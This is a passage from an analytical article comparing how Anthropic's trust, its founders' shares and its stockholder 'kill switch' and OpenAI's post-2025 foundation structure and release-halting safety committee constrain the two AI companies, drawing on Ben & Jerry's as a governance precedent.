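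Fried and Reiter have the opposite fear, that people who answer to nobody may do too much, harming investors and defeating their own purpose. Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value in the fight that followed, and in 2022 it gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to keep selling permanently. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board nearly wiped out the investors and, in their view, may have made the company less safe, because its most safety-minded researchers later left.

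They therefore approve of Anthropic's supermajority rule, which they call a "kill switch". They argue that trustees should be less likely to act rashly if they know that stockholders can end the trust and remove its directors, but accept that the same rule makes trustees more likely to do too little.

Two failures are not much evidence, as the authors partly acknowledge, and the OpenAI case is the weaker one. Nobody can observe how safe OpenAI would have been if Altman had stayed away, or if the board had never fired him. The authors also defended the kill switch in May 2026, before Anthropic disclosed the founders' special share. If the founders' 50.1 percent counts towards the supermajority, outside investors cannot reach that threshold without them. The safeguard for investors would then mainly protect the founders, whom a safety-minded board might most need to overrule.

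That possibility makes Weiss's argument more relevant to Anthropic than it was in 2023. According to Fried and Reiter, Weiss warns that an indispensable founder can block a startup's focus on safety even without special legal rights. Anthropic's founders now have both that leverage and special legal rights. Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with management would have to go through the effort of removing directors, and "may not be able to remove a majority".

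Anthropic has publicly answered that the trust was never meant to run the company. In 2023 it said that it did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions, where safety and profit usually align. It said the trust was for extreme events and would work mainly by making directors think about catastrophic risks before a crisis. In its 2026 announcement about Bernanke, Anthropic described the trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Both statements can be true if directors behave differently because they know who can replace them. But founders, staff and stockholders would have the most reason to use the override during an extreme event, so the strength of Anthropic's answer depends on how hard the override is to use.

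### OpenAI since October 2025

OpenAI kept nonprofit control when it reorganised in October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove every director of the commercial company, which became a public benefit corporation. After the reorganisation, the foundation held 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft held about 27 percent. Investors now own ordinary stock with no cap on their returns, but even a large stake does not let them choose the board.

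The clearest improvement is a way for the foundation to restrain the company without firing anyone. An agreement with California's attorney general lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The chief executive or a deputy normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. In 2023 the directors' most visible tool was firing the chief executive, which put the whole company at risk. Stopping one release would do the company far less harm, and employees would be less likely to resign over it.

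However, this power would not have resolved the old board's complaint about Altman's candour, because a committee that gets incomplete information from management may not know which release to stop. The agreement does strengthen the committee's position in such a dispute, since a state official has put its authority in writing and can enforce it.

The foundation's independence is another weak point. Fried and Reiter found that it had put all but one of its directors on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Ellen Aprill, a legal scholar who defended the old board's conduct, told Stokel-Walker that for people on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He attends the commercial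 board as an observer without a vote.

Nothing in the new structure stops employees from leaving or Microsoft from hiring them. The foundation's wealth now depends heavily on the company's share price, so its directors would damage the charity's assets if they set off a walkout. OpenAI has no equivalent of Anthropic's kill switch, so if the foundation dismissed Altman again, investors and staff would have no vote to bring him back, and their strongest leverage would again be the threat to leave.
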